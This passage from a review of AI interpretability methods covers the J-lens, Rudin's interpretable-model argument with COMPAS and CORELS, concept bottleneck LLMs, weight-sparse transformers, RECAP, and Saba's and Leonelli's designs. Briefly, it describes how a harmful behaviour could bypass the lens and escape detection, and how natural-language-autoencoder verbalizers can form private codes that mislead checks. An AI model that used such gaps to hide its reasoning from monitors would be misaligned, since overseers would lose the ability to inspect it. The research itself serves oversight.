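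The J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, so the directions it finds are linked to words partly by design. A better test is whether it can reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write out. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to 6.

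In a test of 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space component of the unspoken step changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from getting back into the J-space. So the words in the lens often name something the model uses to reach its answer.

### What lies outside the J-space

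Much of a language model's routine work doesn't depend on these directions. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

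The result was similar for line lengths. The model could continue a text and break its lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines.

They also looked at features from a sparse autoencoder. After they excluded features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% were closely aligned with the J-space. Most of those outside it dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. For example, one responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

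Finally, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still judge a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at translating, writing sonnets and answering questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Its performance in mathematics fell less if it wrote out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

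The J-space contains what the model is ready to output, but people can also describe some of the other 90% of the model's activity. For example, "it keeps track of the length of the line" and "it responds to the first digit of a page range" clearly describe parts of that activity. Researchers had to find these descriptions by experiment because they couldn't read them off from the model's own vocabulary.

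The lens also misses some things the model could output in words. It has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" appeared as "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly fixed this with a version built from about 12,700 whole words, which detected "blackmail" directly. However, someone has to choose the words in advance. They also trained a model to propose whole phrases for a smaller Claude model, and these phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in a rescaled version of the activations.

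At some tokens, the researchers couldn't make sense of the lens's words. Even when the words make sense, the lens only ranks them and doesn't show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related, so a thought log would need more than the lens provides. For safety checks, a greater worry is that a harmful behaviour might become as automatic as breaking lines. It could then bypass the J-space, and the lens wouldn't detect it.

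## Do models built to be explainable do better?

People who distrust explanations added after training usually advise building a model that doesn't need them. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (Michael, 2021) recommends learning methods that produce directly explainable models, because a surrogate such as a TREPAN tree doesn't show how the network works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for this advice.

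### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original on every input, people could use it instead of the original. An explanation that matches on 90% of inputs is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

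Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. The linear model could therefore have used race where COMPAS used something else.

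She would replace COMPAS with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS made correct and incorrect predictions at similar rates, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. CORELS looks for the list *f* that minimises error(*f*) + λ × size(*f*), where size is the number of if-then rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. This kind of search is intractable in the worst case, but CORELS finished this one in under a minute. Short lists also give clerks fewer chances to make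 mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. She claims more broadly that simple models and neural networks usually do about equally well on tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped more than switching algorithms, because it led the team to errors in the data.

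Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states a stricter version, requiring anyone who deploys a black box to prove that no such alternative exists. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but her examples come mostly from criminal justice, medicine, energy and finance. The words in a rule list come from the column headings in its data, but a language model's activations have no such labels. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts her criticism of explanations added after training but points out that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Making a language model explainable by design therefore requires changing the language model itself.

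### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores an input on a list of named concepts, then makes its prediction from those scores alone. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built this into language models that sort texts into categories:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each category, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
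2. A separate model scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if ChatGPT listed the concept for a different category from the text's own.
4. A pretrained language model learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A final layer learns to predict the category from a weighted sum of the scores, with most weights close to zero.

One reviewer praised a restaurant's lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classified the review as negative. When the researchers switched off "overpriced", the scores for flavour and portion size dominated and the prediction became positive.

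These are the accuracies, in per cent, with an ordinary model of the same kind for comparison:

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Bottleneck | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Bottleneck without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |

The bottleneck therefore barely reduces accuracy on these tasks, which supports Rudin's view that accuracy and interpretability needn't conflict. But each task only requires choosing among 2 to 14 categories.

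### Do the concepts mean what their names say?

A concept's score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, a network might raise the score for "overpriced" when a reviewer complains about rude staff, because this improves its predictions. The final layer still depends on the score, but it would be false to explain the prediction by saying that the network detected a complaint about price.

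Step 3 seems to allow leakage. Suppose a positive review says a meal was overpriced but worth it, and the similarity score for "overpriced" is 0.6. ChatGPT listed that concept for negative reviews, so the correction changes the score to 0. The network then learns a score that partly reflects whether the review is negative. The correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but the results don't show how much of this came from better concepts rather than from mixing in the answer.

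Another result suggests leakage. Switching off "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions on Yelp from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews (79%) described something as overpriced. In the other 564, the score may have reflected a different complaint, unless the language model missed some mentions of overpricing.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate how well each concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest on it. The average was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. However, the strongest examples can make a label look better than it is, as Huang and colleagues found with the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The training labels may also be wrong. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that concept labels written by language models vary in reliability and that earlier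 methods ignored this during training. They propose measuring the uncertainty and taking it into account.

Leakage is a bigger problem when a model generates text, because a short list of concepts can't determine the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added unnamed units next to the concept layer, but the final layer could then use these instead of the concepts. To prevent this, they trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed units, and trained the units to carry no information the classifier could use. With this training, turning up a concept produced encyclopedia text of the intended category 76% of the time, compared with 21% without it.

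The bottleneck model's Yelp reviews were less fluent than an ordinary model's, as measured by how hard they were for another language model to predict (a perplexity of 13.0 against 6.6), but its encyclopedia text was slightly more fluent. Sun and colleagues consider these differences too small to matter, since the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can rise to around 500.

The explanations are very coarse, though. The model that wrote news had only four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. Its concepts can show that it is writing about sport, but its choice of a particular player or verb depends on the unnamed units. Both kinds of bottleneck model also start from an ordinary pretrained network, and they make it no clearer how that network arrived at the score for "sport" or "overpriced".

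### A network with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to simplify the whole network without choosing concepts in advance. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others.

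For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance, freezing each removed part at its average value. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed the circuit and kept everything else, the model did badly.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark.

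Another circuit determines whether a list is nested and therefore needs two closing brackets instead of one. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the model treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. But in 100 tokens they average only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. The description of the circuit predicted a fault that nobody had noticed, which is better evidence that the description is correct than a good fit to known examples.

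Training made these parts easier to describe, but researchers still had to come up with descriptions such as "quote detector" afterwards. They spent about a day on each circuit and interpreted only three, which they had picked because they looked simple. One of the three was only partly clear. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

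Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the best ordinary ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3.

### Training a model so that its states can be read

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, makes a more modest change. Someone chooses certain facts in advance, such as whether a given word appeared in the recent text, and training keeps those facts readable in the model's activations. The method, RECAP, attaches simple linear classifiers called heads, which predict the chosen facts from an activation. The model then minimises

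(error in predicting the next token) + *w* × (error of the heads)

where *w* sets how much the heads matter. Because the heads' errors also adjust the model's own weights, the model learns to store the facts in a form that a linear classifier can read.

Dingeto changed the model because of an audit of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), whose reconstruction score is a weak test of whether their claims are true. Like Denamganaï's test, the audit makes one claim false at a time and measures how much worse the rebuilt activation becomes. The claim counts as grounded if the activation worsens by more than a threshold. A released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter.

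The audit then compares grounding with truth. This requires knowing every fact, so Dingeto used artificial texts made from templates. In all five runs with standard training, some of the wording was grounded but false. To test whether this wording was a private code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's output. Grounding of the suspect claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. The experiment shows that ordinary NLA training can produce such codes, at least in a toy setting, although paraphrase tests on larger NLAs had found little sign of them. When the target model had been trained with RECAP, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts almost perfectly and the codes disappeared.

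The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small but real language model that Dingeto trained further with and without the heads. In the table, AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.95–1.00 |
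| Words stated by the verbalizer that are correct | 6% | 44% |
| Words present in the text that the verbalizer states | 7% | 29% |
| Probe ranks true claims above false ones (AUC) | 0.823 | 0.965 |

More than half of the words the verbalizer stated were still wrong, so Dingeto recommends using the probe to check the text. The probe also separated true from false words with an AUC of 0.95 when an attacker replaced a true word in a description with the false word that worsened the reconstruction score least. Under the same attack, the AUC of a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

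With 64 chosen words, RECAP lowered the probability the model gave to the correct next token by about 1% on average, a drop that may not be real. With 512 words, it fell by 13–18%. For words that nobody had chosen, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. The facts also become unreadable within a few hundred steps of further training unless the heads stay in place. RECAP helps people check what an activation contains, but not why the model gave its answer, because it doesn't make the model use the stored facts. Changing those facts barely affected the model's behaviour.

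### Two designs that nobody has built

Saba, who argues that networks can never be explained, proposes a symbolic alternative in *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (2023). He credits the success of language models to learning from how people use words, and wants to store the results as symbols instead of weights. His procedure identifies which properties people can sensibly apply to which things. For example, it makes sense to call an apple delicious, but not a Thursday. Cars, computers and couches can all be assembled, but only cars and computers can run, so those two belong together on a lower branch of a hierarchy.

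A word's meaning is then a set of labelled relations, each with a weight for how typical it is. In one of Saba's examples, "book" has weights of 0.75 for popularity and 0.73 for controversy, while "publication" has 0.72 and 0.71. Subtracting each difference from 1 gives similarities of 0.97 and 0.98, which average 0.975. Readers can trace that average back to popularity and controversy because the relations were labelled from the start.

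However, Saba filled in his sample lists by asking GPT-4, a network of the kind he calls "hopelessly unexplainable". People can read the lists but not GPT-4's reasons for choosing the entries. He also leaves using these meanings to understand language for future work, so there is no system whose performance could be compared with a language model's. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) still presents the idea as a suggestion.

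Leonelli's Glassbox Framework uses a language model but makes the decision with a Bayesian network, a diagram of named variables linked by probabilities, which experts draw up in advance. For a benefits claim, the variables might be employment, income, residency and past contributions. The language model reads the applicant's file and proposes a value for each variable.

In Leonelli's invented example, the language model reports that the applicant is unemployed but also detects signs of a regular income. The Bayesian network flags the conflict and prompts the language model to recheck the income evidence. The network then calculates a 0.87 probability that the applicant is eligible. An applicant who disagrees can challenge a particular step, such as the record of contributions.

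The language model's readings only shift the probabilities. Suppose 10% of unemployed applicants have a regular income, and the signs in the file are four times as likely if the applicant has one as if they don't. The odds of a regular income then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

Leonelli says nobody yet knows how to translate ordinary language into these variables reliably, or how to turn a language model's confidence into the likelihoods the calculation needs. If the language model regularly misreads files, the Bayesian network will calculate correctly from false information, and its tidy record may make the mistake more convincing. The framework also has the same gap as a concept bottleneck. It would explain why an unemployed applicant qualifies, but not why the language model classified the applicant as unemployed.

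### Where adding ends and building in begins

Concept bottlenecks and RECAP both change how the network works, so they count as building explainability in. But both can be applied to a network that has already been trained, as long as its weights can still be changed. Sun and colleagues converted trained networks into concept bottleneck models. Dingeto says that RECAP can't be added to a frozen model, but tested it by training Pythia further.

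Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. This method explains the ordinary model after training, but it relies on a model built to be interpretable. As with a transcoder, the stand-in may not work the same way as the model it is used to explain.

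Once an explanation shapes training, a good score for it can also mean less. Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to their own reconstructions. This removed facts that a probe could previously read from the activations, though the model predicted text as well as before. The activations became easier to reconstruct partly because they contained less information. Low error on RECAP's heads can be misleading in a similar way, so Dingeto reports only what newly trained probes can read. In one run with 512 chosen words, the heads reached a low error by nearly always predicting "absent", and none of the words had become readable to a new probe.
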